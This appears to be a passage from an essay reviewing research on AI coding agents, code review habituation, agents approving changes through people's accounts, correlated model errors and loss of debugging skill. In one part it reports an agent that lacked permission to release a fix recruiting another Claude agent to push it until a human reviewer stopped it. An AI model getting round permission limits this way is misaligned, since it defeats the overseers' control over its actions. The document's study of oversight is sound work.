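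Their other checks don't settle the matter either. The size of agents' pull requests stayed about the same, but a change of the same size can be better written. Approval of human work fell, but this would also happen if agents improved and people did not, or if people kept the harder jobs. Reviewers who dealt with several agents became more approving of Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts. This may mean that the reviewers changed, or that the three agents improved at about the same pace.

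The best evidence against improving agents as the explanation comes from a statistical model for each reviewer that predicted approval from the reviewer's experience and the date. Experience predicted approval but the date hardly did, though it should have if agents were steadily improving. But the effects of experience and date are hard to separate, because reviewers gain experience as time passes, and half of them had written no more than 17 reviews. Experience may also improve the code itself, because many reviewers of agents' changes also gave the agent its instructions, and they learn which jobs to delegate and how to describe them.

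Reviewers may also leave fewer comments because they comment differently. Several practitioners in the survey by Rahman and colleagues had stopped writing long educational notes on what looked like raw AI output, since the agent would not learn from them as a junior colleague would. One now leaves a single checklist instead of many inline comments. This reviewer's scrutiny would seem to have dropped sharply in the data of Yu and colleagues.

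The study shows that people became more approving of agents' changes and wrote less about them, but it doesn't show that they caught a smaller share of the errors. To measure that share, researchers would need to know which changes were faulty, just as Anthropic knew which commands were dangerous because it had planted them among its permission prompts. Habituation is still a plausible explanation, given Anthropic's result and the experiments on complacency.

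Trust that starts out justified can also become excessive. In the illustrative example, the error rate halves from 10% to 5%. But reviewers know only about the errors they catch, which fall from 6 per 100 changes to 1.5. To them, the agent seems to make a quarter as many errors as before, when it actually makes half as many. If they review less carefully as a result, they will catch even fewer errors, and the agent will seem better still.

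### Signs that review is holding up

The strongest contrary evidence is that a growing share of agents' changes receives at least some human review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) sampled 3,000 GitHub projects that used agents and traced the history of 2,860. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent pull requests in these projects had received no human review. By February 2026, this share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for human work. The median time to merge an agent's change rose from around 20 minutes to two or three hours.

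This result may be compatible with *Habituation at the Gate* despite the apparent contradiction, because the two studies measured different things over periods that barely overlap. Agarwal and colleagues checked whether changes were reviewed, while Yu and colleagues examined the reviews themselves. Teams may now review more changes and give each one less attention. They may also have started reviewing simple changes that they used to merge unread, which would make the average review shorter and more approving even if reviewers paid as much attention as before.

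Projects also seem to have chosen which changes to leave unreviewed. Among projects that merged some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 41% of refactorings (changes to code structure that should not alter behavior) and 25% of bug fixes. A team that merges an agent's tests without review has less reason to rely on them when it reviews the agent's code, though the ranking otherwise looks sensible given the risks.

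*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that in projects with pull requests from both agents and people, the rate of human involvement in review was almost the same, at 30.1% for agents' work and 30.8% for people's. Across all 33,596 agent pull requests the study examined from AIDev, 61% had no recorded review and another 23% had been reviewed only by other agents, which left 16% with any visible human involvement. The study counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, though a maintainer may have read it and approved it silently.

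Within these projects, people took part differently in reviews of agents' work and human work. About 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. People working alone carried out 25% of the reviews of human work but 8% of the reviews of agents' work. Someone who tells an agent to fix a test may have found a real problem, but has not necessarily judged whether the whole change is right.

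The same caution applies to a result that other researchers often cite as evidence of greater scrutiny. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 conversations about particular pieces of code in 300 GitHub projects. When a person began the review, conversations about AI-written code were 11.8% longer than those about human-written code. Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so the difference is about one additional comment in every five conversations.

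That count includes the agent's replies, which occurred in two thirds of the conversations about AI-written code. In one 16-turn exchange, the agent offered to create a separate pull request and then said it could not, and the reviewer complained that it should have said so before offering. Such conversations take up a reviewer's time but do not necessarily make her review more thorough.

The content of reviewers' comments is more informative than the amount they wrote. Questions meant to clarify the reasons or context made up 31% of their opening comments on human-written code, but only 17% on AI-written code. Reviewers were also more likely to suggest a change to AI-written code without asking anything or pointing out a weakness (33% compared with 12%). Perhaps they doubt that an agent can usefully explain its reasons. But a reviewer would discover the shop's mistake by asking what "inactive"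 means, and could ask the developer who instructed the agent.

Reviewers don't report becoming complacent. Rahman and colleagues asked how willing respondents would be to accept eight kinds of change without further explanation, provided the automated tests passed. For every kind, respondents were less willing to accept AI-written changes than human-written ones. For a refactoring, 52% said they would probably accept a person's work, and 20% said the same of an AI's. The gap was smallest for changes they were reluctant to accept from anyone, such as code for security or for several processes running at once. Experienced reviewers were no less wary than others.

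The true effect of AI authorship is probably smaller, since the question about AI always came after the one about people and also mentioned human explanation. The respondents were also predicting their own behavior, and the survey of developers by Wu and colleagues gives some reason to doubt such predictions. In that survey, developers who knew about security problems with agents more often approved actions without close review. Still, of the 200 respondents who gave a substantive answer about their practices, 63% said they now check more actively, such as by running the code themselves or inspecting the tests. Reviewers who do this may well catch more errors than they did before, regardless of how often they approve changes.

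### How shallow review could make later reviews worse

Agarwal and colleagues' own figures supported opposite conclusions depending on how they counted, so they also tried to explain what might be happening. They collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads, used a language model to filter and label a sample of 3,100, and then identified by hand the causes and effects that practitioners described. They drew a diagram of 26 factors, such as review load and reviewer skill, and 67 relationships between them.

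The central factor is "review depth", the attention a reviewer gives to a change. A heavier load reduces it directly, because people skim, and indirectly, because they lose the motivation to do the job well. Tidy code also reduces it, and one practitioner wrote that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". Scepticism increases review depth but slows reviews. A missing rationale weakens review even when the reviewer is attentive, because she can't judge code properly without knowing what it was meant to do.

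The diagram also contains loops. Close review is one way people learn how a system works and what tends to go wrong in it. Reviewers who skim learn less, so they are less able to review the next change well and more tempted to skim it. The loop can also run the other way, when a sceptical reviewer reads closely, learns from it and gets better at spotting faults. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the direction depends largely on how skilled a team's reviewers are and what the team requires them to read.

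The theory describes what practitioners believe, and Agarwal and colleagues present it as a set of claims for others to test. People who write about code review online tend to be enthusiasts, critics or vendors, and AI may have written some of the documents. But the loop would explain why teams with the same agent report such different experiences, and why a team that has long skimmed changes can't simply decide to start reading carefully again. At the shop, a reviewer who has approved a year's worth of customer-account changes at a glance could spend an hour on the deletion job and still not know that some paying customers never log in.

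## When an approval no longer shows that a person decided

The shop's reviewer decides whether to approve the deletion job, however quickly she reads it. On some teams, though, an agent now submits the approval through a person's account. Anyone who later checks who approved the job will find that person's name, even if that person never looked at the code.

### Separation of duties

Separation of duties is the principle that nobody should be able to complete a risky task alone. In a bank, the clerk who requests a payment can't also release it. In software, it usually means that no one approves their own change. A second person may notice a mistake, and a dishonest developer would need an accomplice.

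Platforms such as GitHub, where many teams store and review code, can enforce this by blocking a merge until an account other than the author's has approved it. But the platform can only compare accounts, so the rule works only if each account stands for a different person. That was a fair assumption when a person had to log in and click a button to approve a change. Now one agent can write a change through a developer's account, and another can approve it through a colleague's. The accounts differ, so GitHub allows the merge even if neither developer has read the code.

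Auditors depend on the same assumption. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a company preparing for SOC 2, an audit of how firms protect their customers' data. Under SOC 2, a company should authorise, test and approve its changes in a controlled way. A second person isn't required, but the company offered approvals by someone other than the author as its evidence. A draft of SLSA, a security standard for producing software, is stricter and calls for two trusted people to agree to a change.

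### The approvals at Bashi AI

The company is Bashi AI, a London startup whose software analyses borrowers' financial documents for credit funds. Manji is its technical lead and works with two engineers. During the study period, Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel, mostly through Manji's own GitHub account. Some sessions wrote code, one reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, and another merged changes.

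The study covers all 786 pull requests that the team merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji associates 657 of them, or 84%, with agents. Of these, 229 carried a marker, such as a line naming the agent as co-author. The other 428 had no marker but came from the lead's account, where agent sessions opened nearly all pull requests. Of the 342 unmarked pull requests that could be checked against saved transcripts, agent sessions had opened 330.

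From 3 October, the team strictly enforced the rule that someone other than the author had to approve each change. Excluding automatic bot updates, 263 pull requests then entered the main code, all with an approval from a second account. In 192 cases, that account belonged to one of the engineers. In the other 71, or 27%, an agent session had submitted the only valid approval through the lead's account. The code in 57 of those 71 also carried markers showing that an agent had worked on it, yet GitHub's records looked as if two people had agreed. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached the live product.

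Manji made some of the decisions and had a session pass them on. Manji left others to sessions, with instructions to review critically, but nobody recorded who made which decisions.

GitHub's records show which account approved which version of the code, and when. The transcripts, which preserve each session's commands and messages, also show that a session submitted the approval after a model had examined the code. Neither shows whether a person read the change or who decided to accept it. Claude Code deletes the transcripts after about 30 days, so a team that wants to know next year who approved the deletion job may have only the account name.

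Manji also devised a test for whether a merge was valid. It has two conditions:

1. Before the merge, an account other than the author's approved the exact revision that the team merged, and the approval still stood.
2. The required automatic check ran on that same revision, and both started and passed before the merge.

The exact revision matters because code can change after someone approves it. If an agent adds a line to the deletion job after the review, the approval covers only the earlier version. All 263 merges into the main code passed the test. The team made 332 merges in total after it began working under the rule in late September, and 24 of them failed the test, either before strict enforcement began or outside the main code.

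But a merge can pass this test and still be one of the 71, because the test checks only accounts, revisions and times. The record can also omit conditions attached to an approval. One engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that someone fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes went in without the fix.

The same engineer used review agents to read the changes, run the tests and draft the reviews, then checked the agents' findings and decided what to post. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers, so the number of merges that rested on an approval submitted by an agent may be higher than 71. Both engineers said that review had mattered when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or boundary values.

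Manji was one of the three people on the team studied, chose which incidents to record, and managed the two engineers who answered the survey. Strict enforcement had lasted only two weeks when the study ended, and no auditor has examined the evidence. The counts are more reliable than the survey answers because they come from platform records and saved commands. They can't show how common the problem is elsewhere, but any team whose agents use people's accounts could have it without knowing.

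### What agents catch when they review code

If an agent's review is good, it may matter less that no person looked. Many organisations seem to be counting on this. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which 47% said their organisations relied on agents to review code those same agents had written. The survey was run by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers, and sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review.

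Agents have become much better at finding bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) collected bugs that people had found in real projects and traced each one to the pull request that introduced it. Agents then reviewed those pull requests without being told that they contained bugs. On 1,000 tasks from public projects, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its first five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for a model from about five months earlier. The best agent found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those they had missed. Each review cost about three dollars.

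Results were up to 25.5% worse on 800 tasks from a large company's private code. Fewer of the bugs in those tasks were visible in the changed lines, and finding them more often required knowledge of the project. Spotting the shop's mistake also requires such knowledge, because nothing in the deletion job shows that some paying customers never log in.

Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the public bugs. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs in the benchmark, and the agent found 64.2% of the other half, or another 32.1% of the total. The calculation assumes that people would review as well if they could see the agent's comments. The paper cites an experiment in which AI reviews helped expert developers find additional minor problems but no additional serious ones.

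Agents find it harder to decide whether a change is right than to list possible faults. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a web framework. All the patches had passed their original tests, but 55 failed a stricter test. At low effort, the models accepted between 65% and 78% of those 55. At high effort, they still accepted between 45% and 51%. Some of these acceptances may have been reasonable, because for 32 of the 55 patches the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked.

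Other tests also found that models judge code poorly. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked models whether finished code was correct, and the models were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), which used different bugs and agents, even the strongest systems detected only about a third of known defects.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested agents differently. Yang and colleagues counted an agent as successful if one of its five comments named the bug, with no penalty for false alarms. They also used bugs that somebody had eventually noticed, while Shen and colleagues chose patches that had already passed one set of tests. An agent that has to approve or reject such a patch can't succeed by listing five possible bugs.

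Agents can also be too strict. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent accepted none of 157 faulty small programs, but it also rejected 26 of 143 correct ones. It was free to run the code, but in nearly every case where it ran commands, it first replaced the program with its own version and ran only that.

### How often developers reject an agent's comments

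Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied how developers in 239 GitHub projects responded to CodeRabbit's comments. Developers answered only 31,073 of the 332,693 comments. Of the comments they answered, they rejected 56.3%, accepted 36.4% and discussed the rest. They commonly rejected comments for being wrong, redundant, beyond the scope of the change or inconsistent with the way the team wrote code. Someone who agrees with a suggestion can make the change without replying, so the answered comments probably included a higher share of bad ones than the rest.

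*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by looking at whether a person had dealt with each comment. Developers had not acted on about 29% of the 54,713 comments it examined from Copilot, Cursor and Codex. This figure may be too low, because the study mostly relied on developers marking comments as resolved, which they can do without changing any code. Developers who explained why they hadn't acted most often said that the suggestion was incorrect or that they had written the code that way on purpose.

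Agents sometimes object to a correct change or miss a faulty one because they don't know what the team intended. A person has to sort the good comments from the bad, and if many are bad, she has reason to skim the next batch.

### Why two reviewers can miss the same error

A team might hope to make up for one agent's weaknesses by adding another. Suppose that two reviewers each miss 20% of errors, and an error escapes only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, meaning that one reviewer's miss makes the other's no more likely, then 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of errors escape. If their misses are correlated, the share is higher. For two reviewers who each miss a share *p*, with a correlation of *r* between their misses, it is

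share both miss = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.5, this gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, so 12% of errors escape, three times the 4% that would escape if the reviewers were independent. Out of 100 errors, the first reviewer misses 20. An independent second reviewer would catch 16 of those, but the correlated one catches only 8. In general, the second reviewer removes a share *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) of the errors. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the benefit of a second review, and a correlation of 1 eliminates it.

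*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closest to measuring this for reviewers. The experiment planted 150 errors in 30 short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. In one pair of reviews, a Claude model found 56 errors and an OpenAI model found 64, but both missed the same 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54. These counts give a correlation of about 0.31 between the two models' misses.

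The mixed pair found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the Claude model. But two reviews by the OpenAI model did almost as well, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song matched the reviewers' comments to the errors automatically and did not check the matches by hand.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured whether programs written by different models fail in the same places. This is less direct evidence about reviewing, but a model that makes a mistake when writing code may well overlook it when reading code. They had twelve models solve 224 problems and combined the programs by majority vote. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.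 When the programs came from the same model, the figure fell below 30%.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) ran 48 agent-written programs on a million test cases. At least two programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with an expected 115 if their failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting still helped, as groups of three failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for single programs.

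Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of three older models had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten newer models 280 chains of 20 coding requests each, and these models also tended to fail together. All ten completed 16% of the chains on the first attempt, and another 16% were completed by none. If the models had failed independently, we would expect fewer than one chain in either group.

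Some of this correlation exists only because some tasks are harder than others, which would affect people too. In a 1986 experiment that Ron and colleagues used as a model for theirs, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately, and many of the programs failed on the same inputs. A human reviewer is most useful if she misses different errors from the agent. Yang and colleagues found some sign that people and agents do miss different errors, since people were better at finding code that would be hard to maintain and agents were better at finding severe bugs.

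Using models from different companies might help at the shop, but neither model would have information about the subscribers, while someone in the sales department would.

### Does a person still need to approve each change?

Monperrus (2026), who co-authored the experiment with 48 programs, makes the most forceful case against mandatory human review in *The End of Code Review*. He argues that agents can serve every purpose of code review, including finding defects, enforcing style and spreading knowledge, and can do so faster and at lower cost than people. He also considers it a dead end to have agents write code and people check it, because agents produce code that looks right, people lack the time to examine it properly, and their approval becomes a formality that delays the work. The evidence on reviewer habituation gives some support to this second argument.

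He accepts that an agent may miss the kind of mistake it tends to make. To reduce missed defects in general, he proposes using several agents, possibly built on different models, and requiring them to agree before a merge. He also wants reviewers to be able to answer "I don't know". He doesn't think accountability requires a person to read every change, because ethical questions belong in software planning and in monitoring after release.

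The paper argues from existing research and reports no new experiment. His own study with Ron and Baudry suggests that the remedy should help, but the shared failures in that study show that agreement between agents is limited evidence.

Monperrus reserves human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. He also leaves a role for people where correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. The deletion job belongs in that last group, but the agents would have no way to detect this, and the developer might not realise it either.

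A trial at Vercel, a company that hosts websites, supports him on routine changes. Vercel's *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that 671 low-risk pull requests skipped human review and the company reverted none of them. Of 513 similar pull requests that people reviewed, it reverted two. This is good evidence that human review added little for changes the company had classified as low-risk, but weaker evidence that the changes contained no errors, because a team reverts a change only after somebody notices a problem.

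Requiring a named person to decide is most justified where an error would be serious and the agents lack some of the relevant knowledge. A person who knows that her name will be on the decision has a reason to find out what "inactive" means, and colleagues know whom to ask later. But if she approves whatever the agents approve, she adds no check, even though the record suggests that she did. For low-risk changes, recording that an agent approved the code is better than asking a busy person to approve it as a formality.

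### What Anthropic and GitHub do

Anthropic has moved some way towards Monperrus's position. Clinton reports in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude writes about 80% of the code the company merges. Several agents automatically review each pull request, each looking for a narrow class of problem. The company sorts its code by risk and keeps strict human approval for some of it. Agents can approve changes to the rest, but the company logs the reasons for each approval, and people check a sample that favours riskier changes. At first, a new review agent only posts comments for people to approve, while the security team tests it by trying to slip malicious changes past it. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* recommends a similar arrangement to customers, with human review reserved for regulated and critical code.

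According to Clinton, requiring agents to prove their findings gave the company more confidence in them, and the share of pull requests that receive substantial review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Automated review would also have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. These are a vendor's figures about its own product. Clinton also writes that the separate review agents "do not share biases and blindspots", but offers no measurement. Giving each agent a different job probably reduces the overlap, but if they all run on Claude, the research on correlated errors suggests that some would remain.

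One of Clinton's examples shows why the company still wants people involved at certain points. An agent that investigates outages could read logs and write reports but had no permission to release a fix. After a model upgrade, it contacted another Claude agent on its own initiative and asked it to push the fix. A human reviewer stopped the change. A second agent's agreement would have been a poor safeguard, since the first agent had looked for one that could help.

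Manji uses GitHub's documentation to describe two policies with contrasting effects on human oversight. Since 1 September 2026, GitHub's Copilot review agent has been able to submit approvals that count towards the number a project requires. But when a developer asks Copilot's coding agent to write a change, that developer's approval does not count. GitHub in effect treats the developer as one of the change's authors, which preserves separation of duties. It can do this because it knows which pull requests its agent wrote. It couldn't have applied this rule at Bashi AI, where the agents used people's accounts and had no separate identities.

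### Who feels responsible for the change

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of people to feel less responsible for something when others could also deal with it. Agents add parties to the process without adding anyone who can answer for the result. In the survey that Kerner reports, LeadDev asked who is accountable if one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. The most common answer, given by 48% of respondents, was the person who had requested the change, while 14% named the person who had approved it.

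The person who requested the change knows its purpose but may have left the checking to others. The person whose account approved it may have relied on an agent's findings. At the shop, the developer could assume that her colleague had examined the deletion job, and the colleague could assume that she had settled what "inactive" meant, so each would have a plausible reason not to ask.

Manji suggests that a team should at least state what a person's approval means. For the Bashi AI engineer who used review agents, approval meant that the engineer had checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, but had not necessarily read every line. An auditor, or a colleague deciding whether to take a second look, might have assumed it meant more.

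## How engineers lose the ability to diagnose and repair failures

Suppose the shop's deletion job passes every check and runs overnight. The next morning, the program that renews subscriptions fails because it can't find the details of customers it needs to charge. Code review can no longer help, so someone has to connect the errors with the overnight job, stop it from running again and restore the accounts. People learn to do this mostly by dealing with failures, and agents are starting to take over that work too.

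### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in chemical plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a process partly because they consider its operators unreliable, but they leave those operators the tasks nobody could work out how to automate, including taking over when something unusual goes wrong. An operator then needs more skill than usual, but has spent months watching a machine do the work.

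An experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of monitoring the plant instead of controlling it, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. He struggles to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own corrections. An engineer who restarts the wrong program during an outage has the same difficulty, because the restart adds new errors to the ones she was trying to explain.

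The people supervising automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand. Bainbridge also worried that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have. Most senior software engineers today likewise learned to find faults before agents could do it for them. Bainbridge argued that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to step in.

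### Skill, knowledge and awareness

An engineer can lose three things, at different speeds. One is general skill, the ability to find faults in any system by forming a hypothesis about the cause, thinking of a test that could rule it out, and narrowing the search. This skill fades over months or years without practice.

Knowledge of a particular system includes which programs depend on each other and what has changed recently. An engineer who is excellent at debugging may not know that the shop has a deletion job. Bainbridge argued that people develop such knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, and that they find it harder to recall when they need it less often. In software, each merge also makes this knowledge more out of date, which happens faster when agents produce more changes.

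Awareness of the present situation means knowing what is failing, when it started and what people have already tried. Plant operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn the current state of the plant. Someone called in halfway through an outage has to catch up while customers wait.

### Taking over when automation fails

Human factors researchers call the difficulty of taking over from automation the "out-of-the-loop performance problem". People who are out of the loop may take longer to notice a failure, decide whether to intervene and find the right action, or may fail to do so at all, according to a review by Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*.

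Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes decisions using stored rules, and gave people different degrees of control over it. When the program failed, poor awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought awareness was poor most likely because people had switched from working things out to passively taking in information.

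A 2014 meta-analysis combined this experiment with 17 others. Jamieson and Skraaning, who are sceptical about research of this kind, call its criteria for selecting studies reasonable. The experiments used different measures, so the analysis ranked the conditions in each one from least to most automated and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. Leaving ties aside, it is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

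Three degrees of automation make three pairs to compare. If people do worse after every step up in automation, τ = (0 − 3)/3 = −1.

People performed better with more automation while it worked (an average τ of +0.51). In the nine experiments that measured performance after the automation failed and people had to take over, they performed worse with more automation (−0.34). Awareness also tended to be lower with more automation (−0.29). Endsley and Kiris's experiment found one of the strongest effects on takeover performance (−0.84). Because the analysis used only ranks, these figures measure how consistently people did worse, not how much worse they did.

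The meta-analysis is often cited for another result, that automation does the most damage when it goes beyond analysing information and starts choosing actions. For experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with takeover performance was −0.90. But only two of those six experiments had measured takeover, so the evidence for a precise boundary is weak. Such a boundary would matter for agents, which moved from suggesting actions to taking them some time ago.

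Some experiments found no such effect. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) had 30 students eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen, with ten levels of automation. In some runs the automation failed three times, and the students had to manage alone for a minute. Their fuller article, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), contributed a correlation of almost exactly zero to the takeover average. While the automation worked, the students did best when they chose the strategy and the computer carried it out.

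In a simulator study that Gouraud and colleagues describe, pilots with more automation and nothing to do thought about unrelated matters instead of planning the rest of the flight. Supporters of automation often hope for the opposite, that it will free people to think ahead.

How far any of this applies to software is uncertain. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that laboratory results can predict performance in complex systems, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. Most of the 18 experiments tested students. An engineer handling an outage also usually has minutes or hours to act, can read records of what happened before she arrived, and can often restore the previous version without understanding the fault. But Kaber and Endsley's students already knew the task they were taking over, while she may first have to find which of several hundred programs is failing.

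The experiments seem most relevant to the loss of awareness, which can happen within a single session. They are too short to show how general skill fades.

### Learning a library with and without AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied whether people acquire a skill in the first place. They recruited 52 programmers, most with at least seven years' experience, who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) for writing programs that do several things at once, such as continuing to work while they wait for data.

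Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They first wrote a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, then wrote code to retrieve records and handle missing ones. All had instructions and web search. Half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could read their code and write a complete, correct solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI help.

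The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the available marks, although the paper gives the difference as 17% and Anthropic's summary reports averages of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group. Either way, the effect is fairly large (0.74 standard deviations, p = 0.010). The AI group did not finish significantly faster, though everyone in it completed the second task and four people in the other group ran out of time.

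The gap was widest on debugging questions, in which participants had to find and explain errors. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, but they have a plausible explanation. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical AI user. Many of the extra errors came from misunderstanding Trio, so participants had to learn how it works to continue.

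Shen and Tamkin then watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the AI | People | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
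| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it check and fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

People in the first three groups all tried to understand the code, and they scored about as well as those without AI, or better. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it in made no notable difference. The slowest and lowest-scoring group kept asking the AI to find the fault for them, and a tired engineer might use an agent the same way during an outage.

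But the study randomised only access to the AI. Participants chose how to use it, so those who asked about concepts may have been better learners to begin with. The 86% also comes from two people.

Shen and Tamkin's result doesn't show that AI makes its users "slower and dumber", a reading Goedecke objected to in *How does AI impact skill formation?*. The people who pasted in the AI's code finished fastest, and nobody lost an ability they had before. They learned less about one library in one session, and no job depended on their knowing it. Shen and Tamkin expect that an agent would leave people even less to learn from because it requires less participation, but they did not test one.

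### Replications and longer studies

The closest thing to a replication is Shen and Tamkin's own final pilot, in which 20 people did the same two tasks. The AI users again scored lower, by 1.7 standard deviations, but this time they were also faster. The researchers assumed the pilot had exaggerated the effect because it was so small. Such experiments are also hard to run online. In two earlier pilots, a quarter to a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway.

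Trials in other fields had similar results, with one exception. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a trial with about a thousand high-school students, in which access to GPT-4 raised scores on maths practice by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. In another trial, 968 people practised empathic communication themselves while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by almost one standard deviation. The effect may therefore depend heavily on whether the learner or the AI does the practising. The review notes that the trials assigned people a type of AI help but did not control how they used it.

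Field evidence over longer periods is much weaker. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) compared cohorts of users training for elite-level skills and found that they practised differently, in a pattern consistent with help from AI. The difference did not come from established users taking up AI, and the paper doesn't claim that AI caused it. Its evidence that AI use harms learning comes from Shen and Tamkin's experiment, so it doesn't independently confirm their finding.

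None of these studies followed experienced engineers to see whether they got worse at finding faults. Bainbridge described that decline, and it is reasonable to expect it in software, but it has not been measured there.

### When the agent investigates first

Google's *AI in SRE* (site reliability engineering, the job of keeping services running) describes the development of agents for complex on-call duties, which involve responding when a service fails. In the shop's case, such an agent might see that the renewal program is failing because some customer records are missing, change the program to skip those customers, and close the alert. The errors would stop, but three weeks later subscribers would complain that their subscriptions had lapsed, and by then the shop might have overwritten the backup that held their details.

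Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in this way, as cockpit automation hid the ice on the wing. An engineer who had investigated the first errors herself might have made the same hasty repair, but she would have seen which customers were missing and might have remembered them when the complaints arrived.

Great Circle (2026) distinguishes an immediate loss of awareness from a slower loss of skill. An engineer who worked on a service last week may notice that something about it looks odd today, but if an AI did that work, she has nothing to compare today with. SigNoz, which sells monitoring software, lists three things engineers stop doing when AI does them: reading raw logs, without which they lose awareness of the present failure; forming hypotheses, which is the core of general skill; and working out how the parts of the system fit together. SigNoz uses the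 term "never-skilling" for what happens to junior engineers who never learn to do these things.

Engineers may lose the easy cases first. PagerDuty, which sells incident-response tools, predicts that they will lose this practice, which teaches them to resolve failures and keeps them familiar with the system. InfoQ (2026) reports the same concern from Uptime Labs, which trains people to respond to incidents. Under "the leftover principle", the work left for people becomes stranger and harder as automation takes the routine work.

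Sylvain Kalache points out in Maestro's *AI Fails Like We Do* (2026) that talking to whoever last changed the broken code also helps less than it used to, because that person may never have understood it.

These accounts are arguments, and several come from companies that sell a remedy. They fit the laboratory evidence and what engineers know about their own work, but they don't compare how teams with and without such agents handle the same failure. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) covers a survey by the research firm Coleman Parkes, which concluded that coding agents have moved the main bottleneck from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. The survey was done for Undo, which sells AI-powered root-cause analysis and benefits from that conclusion. Even if the conclusion is right, debugging could become the bottleneck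 because there is more code to debug, without engineers getting worse at it.

### Do people still need these skills?

Agents can diagnose failures very quickly. When Claude Opus 4.5 began returning errors on New Year's Eve 2025, an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Code to investigate, and within seconds it found a fault in the code that processes images. It then found 200 accounts all sending 22 images at the same moment, and then 4,000 accounts created at the same time. Without the agent, the engineer would have recorded a bug and missed the fraud, so in this case the agent made him more aware of the situation.

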